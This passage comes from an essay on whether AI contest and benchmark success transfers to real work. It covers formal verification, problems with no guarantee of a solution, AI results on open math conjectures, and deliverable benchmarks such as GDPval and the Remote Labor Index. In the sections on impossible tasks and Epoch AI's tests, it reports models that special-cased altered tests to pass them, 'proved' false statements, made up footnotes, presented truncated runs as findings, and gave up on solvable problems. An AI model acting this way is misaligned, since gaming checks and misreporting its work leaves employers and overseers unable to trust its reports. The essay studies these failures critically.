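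Transfer in the other direction was stronger. Training on chat requests, without reference answers, improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did. Most of the gain therefore did not require an exact check, which counts against a strict reading of Wei's law. Training with the answer checker worked slightly better on the hardest competition problems.

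AI judges marked the conversation tests, so some of the chat-trained model's advantage could have come from learning a style that such judges score highly. The researchers repeated part of the marking with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained model still came first, though on AlpacaEval 2 its lead over the mathematics-trained model shrank from about 31 points to 13. It also kept most of its lead on Arena-Hard when the scores were adjusted for length and formatting.

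The models were far smaller than those of leading AI companies, and each test required a single reply. Yin and colleagues did not study long jobs with tools. A conversation test is also very different from running a project, so the results don't show how much mathematics practice would help an agent run one.

Evidence from leading models is mostly indirect. Epoch AI found that they had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game on which developers probably hadn't trained them. The models also did nearly as well at large programming projects in rare languages as in common ones. These are strong signs of flexible reasoning, but a program could check the results in both cases. Epoch AI considers it an open question how far such gains extend to tasks that are harder to verify, though it thinks it entirely possible that models now improve at everything together.

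### Proving that software is correct

What a program can check also changes over time. Ordinary tests run software on particular inputs, so they can miss a fault that appears only on others. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof that the software has a certain property for every input within stated limits. It has long been too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

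AI systems that can prove famous conjectures could plausibly reduce that cost. A proof could show, for example, that no input up to a set size can make a program crash with a memory error.

This would let employers trust more about a program's security without reading its code. It would also give AI developers a stricter check to train against, because getting a false proof past a proof checker is much harder than getting faulty code past a few tests.

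But somebody has to decide what to prove. Keles, a programmer who writes about verification, argues that a machine can check only the facts that people state, and that two people would be unlikely to write exactly the same tests for the same system. Most of the faults that METR's reviewers found, such as unclear documentation and hard-to-maintain code, have no agreed mathematical definition. Even a proof may concern the wrong property, since a payroll program that provably never crashes could still be using last year's tax rates.

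## Guaranteed solvability

A contestant starts with a guarantee that the problem can be solved, but most paid work begins without one. If a factory owner asks an engineer to halve the factory's energy use, there may be no affordable way to do it, and neither of them will know until the engineer has spent some time looking. Mathematicians face a similar uncertainty, because a proof checker can confirm a finished proof but can't determine in advance whether there is one to find.

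### What contestants can infer

Contestants know that a problem has a solution, because the proposer had to supply one. They also know that the solution fits the time limit and uses methods familiar to a well-prepared contestant. If an argument at the IMO starts to need university mathematics, the contestant has probably missed something simpler.

Contestants in programming contests can also infer from the input size and time limit roughly how fast a solution must be. Suppose a problem allows a list of 200,000 numbers. Comparing every pair would take about 20 billion comparisons, too many for a time limit of a few seconds, so contestants can conclude that a faster method exists and start looking for it. A programmer with the same slow program at work doesn't know whether a faster method exists.

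The guarantee also affects what people can learn from failing. A contestant who has made no progress after an hour may decide that she has the wrong approach or that the problem is too hard for her, but she knows that it has a solution. At work, each failure is also a reason to suspect that the task can't be done.

### Starting, stopping and changing the question

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem is solvable. If it is, each day's work has a 10% chance of solving it. She works for ten days and fails. That would happen with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if the problem were solvable, and with certainty if it weren't. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the problem is solvable:

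(0.5 × 0.35) ÷ (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.26.

| Failed days so far | Chance that the problem is solvable | Chance of solving it the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |

A contest problem is certain to be solvable, no matter how long someone has worked on it without success, so under the same assumptions the eleventh day of work is as promising as the first.

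The cost of the work and the value of a solution determine whether the analyst should start and when she should stop. If a day costs $500 and a solution is worth $15,000, another day is worthwhile only if it has at least a one-in-thirty chance of success. She should therefore start, but give up after seven failed days. She will solve the problem about a quarter of the time and make an average profit of about $860.

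If she knew that the problem was solvable, she would continue until she succeeded, which would take ten days and leave a profit of $10,000 on average. If she could find out on the first morning whether it was solvable, her average profit would rise from $860 to $5,000, because she would make $10,000 half the time and lose nothing otherwise. That information would be worth about $4,100 to her, and a contestant has it from the start.

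The example assumes that the analyst is equally likely to succeed each day, but people usually try their best ideas first. It also assumes that she is fairly capable. If her daily chance of solving a solvable problem were only 1%, ten failed days would lower the chance that the problem is solvable only from 50% to 47%, because she would probably have failed even if it were. An employer who gave up on automating a task because last year's AI model couldn't do it may therefore have learned very little about whether this year's model can.

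The analyst could also change the question. The factory engineer might find that halving the energy use is hopeless but that a cut of 30% would pay for itself within a year. A contestant who solves an easier problem gets partial credit at best, but the factory owner may be delighted with the smaller cut. To find a good substitute, the engineer has to know why the owner wanted the saving, and the owner may not have explained that in the original request.

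A member of staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the hypothesis, all the important zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line. Claude couldn't prove this, but in August 2026 it made progress on a substitute question by proving that at least 67.2% of them are on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

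### Open problems as a test

Famous open problems in mathematics have exact statements, and any proof someone finds can be checked, but they are not guaranteed to be solvable. This makes them a fairly good test of how much that guarantee affects AI performance.

A conjecture may be false, in which case no one can prove it. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample, which meant that every attempt to prove the conjecture over the previous eighty years had been bound to fail. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the result as the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

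In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some famously difficult problems exactly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that many researchers had doubted it. The same release included an answer to a question about quantum computing that he had helped to pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected. In both cases, people who chose what to work on by following expert opinion could easily have spent years trying to prove the wrong answer.

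Experts also had trouble judging what was within reach. After Claude's partial result in August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* told readers that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that there was "no pathway" from approaches like Claude's to the hypothesis itself. He may have been right about those approaches. But in October OpenAI's release included a weaker form of the hypothesis, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a full proof that he had found with Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

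These successes were part of a broader pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

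The lack of a guarantee therefore didn't stop AI when a task had an exact statement and a checkable answer. For some of the conjectures, a near-universal belief that they were true partly made up for the missing guarantee. Aaronson notes that nobody seriously doubted one of the October results, which shows that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. A solver knew which answer to aim for, but not whether it could find a proof.

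Open problems also come with no guarantee that known methods will be enough. In July, Epoch AI wrote that even AI's most impressive contributions to mathematics had so far applied known techniques. The October results were mixed on this point. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that its proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the paper on the weaker Riemann result describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. A problem can stay unsolved for decades even when a new combination of known methods is enough to solve it.

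### Counting the failures

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which solved problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000. But the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. The model would be far more reliable if OpenAI had tried twenty than if it had tried a thousand.

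In its October release, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it gave the model, or 9%, and it counts only 63% of the 372 as full solutions. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each published result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with failures included, which is still cheap for mathematics of this standard.

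A guarantee of solvability matters most when results are hard to verify. A 9% success rate was good enough for OpenAI because it had the resources to try everything and could discard the failures. About 42% of the published results came with a complete computer-checked proof. For the rest, people have to find the mistakes, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. A company that gave an AI system 4,000 business problems could get the same success rate and be much worse off, because with no quick check, its staff would have to read through more than 3,600 failures to find the 372 useful answers.

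A fixed budget also makes failures easier to count. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website devoted to Erdős's questions, based on interest and difficulty. Each AI system could spend $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). According to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, OpenAI's October release then solved many of the same problems. Astra's failures were therefore poor evidence that those problems could not be solved.

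A task that accepts either a proof or a disproof is also more likely to be solvable than one that accepts only one of these, because a solver can still succeed by disproving a false conjecture. Employers often accept only one kind of answer. For example, they may ask for a way to cut costs when the most useful answer might be that nobody can cut them any further.

### A benchmark that may include impossible tasks

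Epoch AI gave up the guarantee of solvability in another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Its tasks are questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, but a program can check any proposed answer. One task was to construct a polynomial, an expression built from powers of *x*, whose solutions have a particular kind of symmetry.

This kind of checking program can recognise a suitable polynomial, but it can't confirm a claim that none exists. A suitable polynomial might also exist but be too large to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a target of at least an 80% chance that each problem in the pilot set of 14, released in January 2026, was solvable as stated. The contributing mathematicians often found it hard to say whether the chance was nearer 50% or 80%.

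The benchmark grew to 50 problems in July. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% of them, and probably fewer than 40%, have no solution that the program could accept. If so, even a perfect solver would complete only about 30 to 45. Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores, partly because it retires each problem once somebody solves it. Solving a problem is clear evidence of ability, but a single failure could mean that the model is too weak or that the task is impossible.

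The checking program would give no credit to a model that correctly concluded that a task was impossible. Epoch AI would still mark the problem as solved by AI if the model produced most of an impossibility proof that mathematicians accepted. Epoch AI tries to leave out tasks that specialists expect to be hopeless, and in September it removed one because it was no longer confident enough that a small enough counterexample existed.

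In the January pilot, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions with known answers, which showed that they understood the instructions, but they made little progress on the real tasks. Sometimes they recognised that a problem was open and gave up, which is a poor decision when the problem is probably solvable and an attempt takes little effort. By August, people working with AI had found the polynomial, and a team of three people and Claude had solved another of the benchmark's problems.

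### Human direction and the choice of problem

It isn't always clear how much credit for such a result belongs to AI. Epoch AI first listed the polynomial as a human success, because one of the people who found it said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. As more such cases appeared, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label in September for problems in which people directed the work but would probably have failed without AI.

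The amount of human direction varied a lot in the year's other results. OpenAI says that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of its 372 results (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). The weaker Riemann result was an exception. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't see how much guidance the other prompts contained. Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the full Riemann proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

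Mathematicians had also already chosen most of the questions, having spent decades turning vague curiosity into exact conjectures and deciding which of them mattered. In some research, that is the hardest part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes what he considers his second-best theorem as shockingly easy to prove once he had the preliminaries right. An AI system given the finished statement might have proved it in minutes, but that would not show that it could have thought of the theorem.

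AI can also help choose problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks open problems by repeatedly asking language models which of two is more important. OpenAI's October release included results on 90 of the 500. But the models were comparing existing questions, and ProofAtlas doesn't present the ranking as an expert consensus. Claude's August result is better evidence that AI can find a question, because it went beyond the original request. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told TechSpot that it showed AI could do interesting research as well as solve the problems people give it.

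Mathematicians can misjudge a problem's importance as well. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first Open Problems task solved by AI was a conjecture whose author expected a solution to be publishable. Epoch AI later decided the task wasn't notable enough and removed it. Good problems may also become scarcer. In remarks quoted by Willison, the mathematician Terence Tao warned in September that AI was using up fruitful open problems without replacing them. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas in case someone used AI to solve the problems first.

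For an employer, the value of a solution depends largely on which problem it solves. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects people to find uses for some of the ideas once they understand them. The model's record on those 4,000 problems is strong evidence that it can solve hard problems, but only weakly supports the idea that it could choose which problems a company should work on.

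### Saying that a task is impossible

A useful worker has to be able to say when a task has no solution. Researchers can test whether models can do this by giving them deliberately impossible tasks.

For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from that year's mathematics competitions to make plausible but false statements, then asked models to prove them. For example, a problem that asks for the smallest number with some property could become an instruction to prove that the answer is 12 when it is really 13. The best model, GPT-5, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. A contestant who trusted the organisers might make the same mistake, because real competitions almost never ask for a proof of something false.

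*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did something similar with programming by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written description of the task. No honest solution could pass, and the right response was to report the conflict. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed the altered tests 76% of the time, for example by writing special code for the tested case. Clearer instructions and a way to flag the problem made this less common. Both studies used models from 2025, so they don't show how often the models of late 2026 would do the same.

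Models have also been too confident about problems that were solvable but too hard for them. In First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model responded that it had no solution to the hardest problem, as the company's researchers explain in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

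Training may partly explain the overconfidence. Developers usually keep only practice tasks with a known solution, so a model never earns a reward for answering "this can't be done", even though that is sometimes the right answer at work. Adding some impossible tasks and rewarding models for identifying them might correct this, but developers would need to be sure the tasks were impossible, or they would teach models to give up too early.

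Honest reports of failure can save an employer a lot of checking. Suppose that 20 of an agent's 100 tasks are impossible, and that it completes 72 of the other 80. If it reports success every time, 28 of its reports are false, and somebody has to check all 100 to find them. If it completes the same 72 tasks but admits to 21 of its 28 failures, 72 of its 79 reports of success are true. That is 91% instead of 72%, so its employer can rely on them much more.

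## Whole deliverables and jobs

A landscape designer is doing a task when she works out how many paving slabs a terrace needs. The finished plan she gives the client, with a plant list and costs that a builder can work from, is a deliverable. Her job also includes finding clients, learning what they want, deciding which plan to draw first, and handling the complaint when a terrace floods two winters later.

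Turning tasks into a deliverable means completing every necessary part and making the parts agree. If the slab count is correct but the drawing shows a smaller terrace, the builder will order the wrong amount. The designer's job is to produce the right deliverables month after month and answer for the results. An AI system could be good at most of her tasks and still rarely produce a plan that she could send out. It could also draw excellent plans and be unable to run her practice.

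### When everything has to be right

Suppose a deliverable has twelve requirements, and an AI system meets each of them 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that it meets all twelve is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

A client who needs everything to be right could therefore accept only about 54% of its work.

Real failures are often related, because one misunderstanding can spoil several parts. The share of flawless deliverables could range from 40%, if no two failures occurred in the same deliverable, to 95%, if they always occurred together. An average score across requirements therefore doesn't determine how much of the work is usable.

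To reach the 98% success rate that METR's researcher thought some work requires, a system whose failures are independent would have to meet each of the twelve requirements 99.83% of the time. It could fail on each only about once in 600 attempts, instead of once in 20.

Employers also need the same quality each time. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes a test of business tasks that counts a task as reliably solved only if a model succeeds in all five attempts. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest score, 57.8%. It could have got that score with about a 90% chance of success in each attempt at every task, or by solving 57.8% of the tasks every time and the rest never. An employer would much prefer the second pattern, because it could learn which tasks to hand over to the model.

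The value of partly successful work depends on how easily someone can find and repair the faults. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours, and an AI draft meets 65% of the requirements. If reviewing the draft takes one hour and the repairs take 35% of the original time, the person finishes in four and a half hours. If the draft answers the wrong question, the person reviews it, starts again, and finishes in eleven hours. In some work, faulty output can be discarded instead of repaired, as when a client asks for ten logo ideas and needs only one.

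### Professional tasks with full instructions

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on professional work that comes with full instructions. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who based the 1,320 tasks on their own work. The model receives a request, often with reference files, and must return a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average.

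For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled human and AI deliverables, spending more than an hour on each comparison. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the human's or better 47.6% of the time. Individual judgments were fairly noisy, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The experts could also sometimes guess which work came from AI, for instance because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

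Some of the faults had little to do with professional knowledge. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then told the model to check its work carefully and to look at its files as images. It inspected its deliverables visually 97% of the time, up from 15% before the prompt. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and experts preferred its work five percentage points more often.

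Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval gives the model the full context. When they removed some of it in a separate experiment, the models did worse. GDPval also excludes work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people.

Mercor's APEX-Agents covers fewer professions but gives the agent more to do. Its tasks would take an investment banker, corporate lawyer or management consultant several hours, and the agent has to work across Google's office programs. Gemini 3 Flash led the first results with 24% of tasks correct at the first attempt, according to BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace*. By autumn 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. Mercor has revised the tasks since the first version, so some of the rise may come from changes to the test.

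### Projects that clients paid for

Another advantage of freelance projects as test material is that clients paid for them. For *SWE-Lancer*, Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected freelance programming jobs with a combined price of $1 million. The agent received the job description and the code, and programs tested the finished software. A job's price was a poor guide to whether a model could do it, which is understandable because the price also depends on how many freelancers are available and how urgently the client wants the work.

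The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of freelance work, including architecture, animation, product design and game development. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added other digital work with its makers' permission. The resulting 240 projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average and had an average price of $633. The agent gets the written brief and the files needed. Three trained evaluators then compare its deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

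The researchers first tried marking the work against detailed rubrics, but found that a deliverable, particularly a design, could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards. They therefore asked evaluators to judge the work as a whole, which took 11.4 minutes on average. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, only 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average. The evaluators' comments on all the agents' work pointed to four kinds of problem, and some deliverables had more than one:

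| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Parts that didn't match one another | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one picture to the next. Each picture might have passed an image-generation test on its own, but an architect's client couldn't use the set. Successful projects included sound effects for a video game, logos, and interactive charts for the web.

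Since then the scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Fable 5, compared with a previous best of about 4%. The new runs also had a better set-up, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newer model, Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

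A low success rate can make AI work expensive even when each attempt is cheap. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full budget, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950, more than the professionals' average price. At a success rate of 41.3%, each would cost about $360. These figures are upper limits, because many attempts cost less than $150. But a client would also have to judge which deliverables were good enough without a professional's version for comparison.

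The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this checking with an AI judge that could open and inspect the files. After calibration on older models, the judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9% and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, while human evaluators had found 6.25% and 8.33%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why such work is hard to judge. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file and examine it to catch the problem. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress even though its scores were far too high.

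GDPval and the Remote Labor Index first appeared within weeks of each other, and both supply the brief and have people judge the results, yet the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. A more likely reason for the gap than project length is the Remote Labor Index's large share of visual work, which current agents are worse at making and checking than the documents and spreadsheets common in GDPval. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects also took people much longer than GDPval's tasks, but length probably doesn't explain the gap, because when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken, success did not fall as the work got longer.

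### Epoch AI tests its own work

An organisation can get even closer to paid work by testing AI on its own work. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own job. He also forecast when agents would succeed at them, judging success by whether he would use the result in practice.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
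|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Readable, but Ho preferred to rewrite it | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

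The rebuilt website looked convincing, but many predictions from its economic model, which has more than forty settings, were far from the original's. The article's first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions it was supposed to report on, and offered explanations without evidence. Moving an article normally takes Ho about two hours of dull work. Claude had trouble copying and pasting the text, so he tried ChatGPT Atlas, which copied it but made up the footnotes. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

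Agents have since become better at operating computers. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A 72.6% success rate would still be low for an agent that can publish work.

In October Epoch AI tried the same idea on a larger scale. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

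In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye set 100% as the point at which Epoch AI could hand over a task, and write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if an employee had made it. They also warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

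A single mistake can undermine a report, however good its code and charts are. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do, so a reader who trusted the report would have learned something false.

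Fable 5.1 had a different problem with graphic design. Given many examples of Epoch AI's style, it crammed so much information into a graphic that the main point was hard to see. A human designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

But Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it in its daily work. Removing it makes the overall results look worse, because the remaining tasks are the ones that AI still fails. The October scores therefore leave out the clearest case of successful automation.

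*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November, in which none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to review itself may not fix these weaknesses.

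The 17-point difference comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation, so a few tasks can change the average a lot. Which model scores higher also depends on the type of work. On GDPx, the SemiAnalysis test of fields such as chip design and finance, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 19.3% to 16.4%. Still, an employer who compared the two models on the general index would have expected little difference, but one of them would have left about twice as many requirements unmet at Epoch AI.

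### Low scores that rise quickly

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark rose from 12% to 19.3% in less than four weeks. The benchmark's 206 tasks come from 14 specialised firms. Its finance and legal tasks give no partial credit by default, and nearly every model scored zero on them at launch. Safety filters also lower some models' scores by blocking tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment.

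| Test | What the score measures | First best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Comparisons in which AI's work equals or beats an expert's | 47.6% (2025) | Parity with experts (by February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects done at least as well as by the professional | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Tasks completed correctly | 24% (early 2026) | 75.5% (autumn 2026, revised tasks) |
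| GDPx | Overall score, with no partial credit in law and finance by default | 12% (early November 2026) | 19.3% (late November 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Average share of requirements met | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |

The best model still fails more than half of the freelance projects and every one of Epoch AI's remaining tasks, but success on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. Someone who doubts that AI can replace workers could cite the failures, and someone who expects rapid automation could cite the increase. The arithmetic of twelve requirements helps explain how both results can hold.

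A system that meets each requirement 75% of the time produces a flawless deliverable only about 3% of the time. At 93% per requirement, it produces one about 42% of the time. These two deliverable rates are close to the Remote Labor Index's first and latest scores. Moderate improvement on individual requirements can therefore greatly increase the amount of accepted work, after a long period when improvement seems to have almost no effect.

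The remaining progress may be harder. Going from 75% to 93% of requirements met means cutting the failure rate per requirement from 25% to 7%, which is less than a fourfold reduction. Producing flawless work 98% of the time would require cutting it again by a factor of about forty. This calculation is only an illustration, since real projects have different numbers of requirements and related failures, but it is a good reason not to extend the recent trend in a straight line to full automation.

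Rising scores can also overstate how much the models themselves have improved. The later agents on the Remote Labor Index had more time, tools and money, although employers can provide those too. AI developers may also train on tasks resembling a public test. The Remote Labor Index limits this by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private. Mercor checks for a similar problem by adding new questions to public benchmarks. Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% on the original BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and 73.0% on the extended version. The new questions could be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that training on similar material raised the original score.

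### Parity with experts on GDPval

By February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, but AI's measured economic effects were still muted. Epoch AI concluded that the benchmark was falling short as an early indicator of automation, even though hundreds of experts had worked to make it realistic. Kan and colleagues call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for current models, mainly because OpenAI designed it before agents were very useful.

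The lack of an economic effect is weak evidence by itself. Patwardhan and colleagues noted in the original paper that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, and Epoch AI was writing only months after models reached parity. Epoch AI's own tests are more informative. Its staff use AI constantly and handed over the chart task when a model became good enough at it, so slow adoption can't explain why they kept the other tasks. But Ho chose tasks he expected to be fairly hard for AI, so his results are a poor guide to the average office task.

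An AI system can also match experts on GDPval's win rate and still be less useful than they are, because the win rate measures how often judges preferred its deliverables, not how bad the losing ones were. Suppose a system's reports beat an expert's in 60 comparisons out of 100, but its other 40 reports are unusable, while all of the expert's are usable. An employer who couldn't easily tell the system's good reports from its bad ones would do better to hire the expert.

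GDPval reproduces the content of professional work much more realistically than its conditions. Its requests resemble real assignments and its judges know the profession, but someone has already gathered the files and written down what the worker needs to know. Near-parity with professionals on such a test is good evidence that a model can help a professional who prepares the assignment and checks the result. To predict whether an employer can do without the professional, a test would also have to require the model to find the context itself and measure how often its work is acceptable without changes.

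### From deliverables to a job

Ho expected AI to have an even chance of doing all three of his tasks by early 2029, but he did not expect to lose his job by then, because he would move to whatever work AI still did badly. For example, much of his team's preparation for a podcast is thinking of questions. If Claude became better at that, the hard part would be understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho thinks this process can go surprisingly far, because people often don't notice that part of a job is difficult until the rest becomes easy.

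The tests leave out much of the work people would move to. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing with a client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. Mazeika and colleagues therefore accept that an AI system could succeed on every project in the index and still do worse than people at work the index doesn't cover. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor who writes about using AI at work, considers the newest models close to most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many.

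Mazeika and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that workers can keep moving to new tasks. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they took next. An AI system that could do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills, and could learn many of the new jobs too. Ho partly agrees, since he expects AI to overcome the last obstacles in his own job eventually. He disagrees with forecasts that reduce a job to one activity and assume the job will disappear as soon as AI masters that activity.

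## What contest success predicts in people and in AI

Employers usually expect a job applicant with an olympiad medal to be good at more than olympiad problems. A medalist will probably learn fast and cope with unfamiliar work, although the olympiad tested neither directly. People may be too quick to expect the same of an AI model that earns a gold-medal score.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its users think it measures, so it depends on both the test and how people interpret the scores. A good spelling test is still a poor measure of intelligence, even if intelligent people tend to spell well. An IMO score shows how well somebody solves six hard problems in nine hours. Anyone who treats it as a measure of mathematical talent or general ability needs evidence that high scorers also do better at other things.

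### Olympiad contestants as researchers

For mathematical research, that evidence is strong. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part in the IMO between 1981 and 2000, using public records of doctoral theses, publications and prizes. About 22% of them earned a PhD in mathematics. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point out of 42 was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the most predictive. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from one of the ten leading departments. Scores predicted these outcomes even though research problems, unlike olympiad problems, have no known solution.

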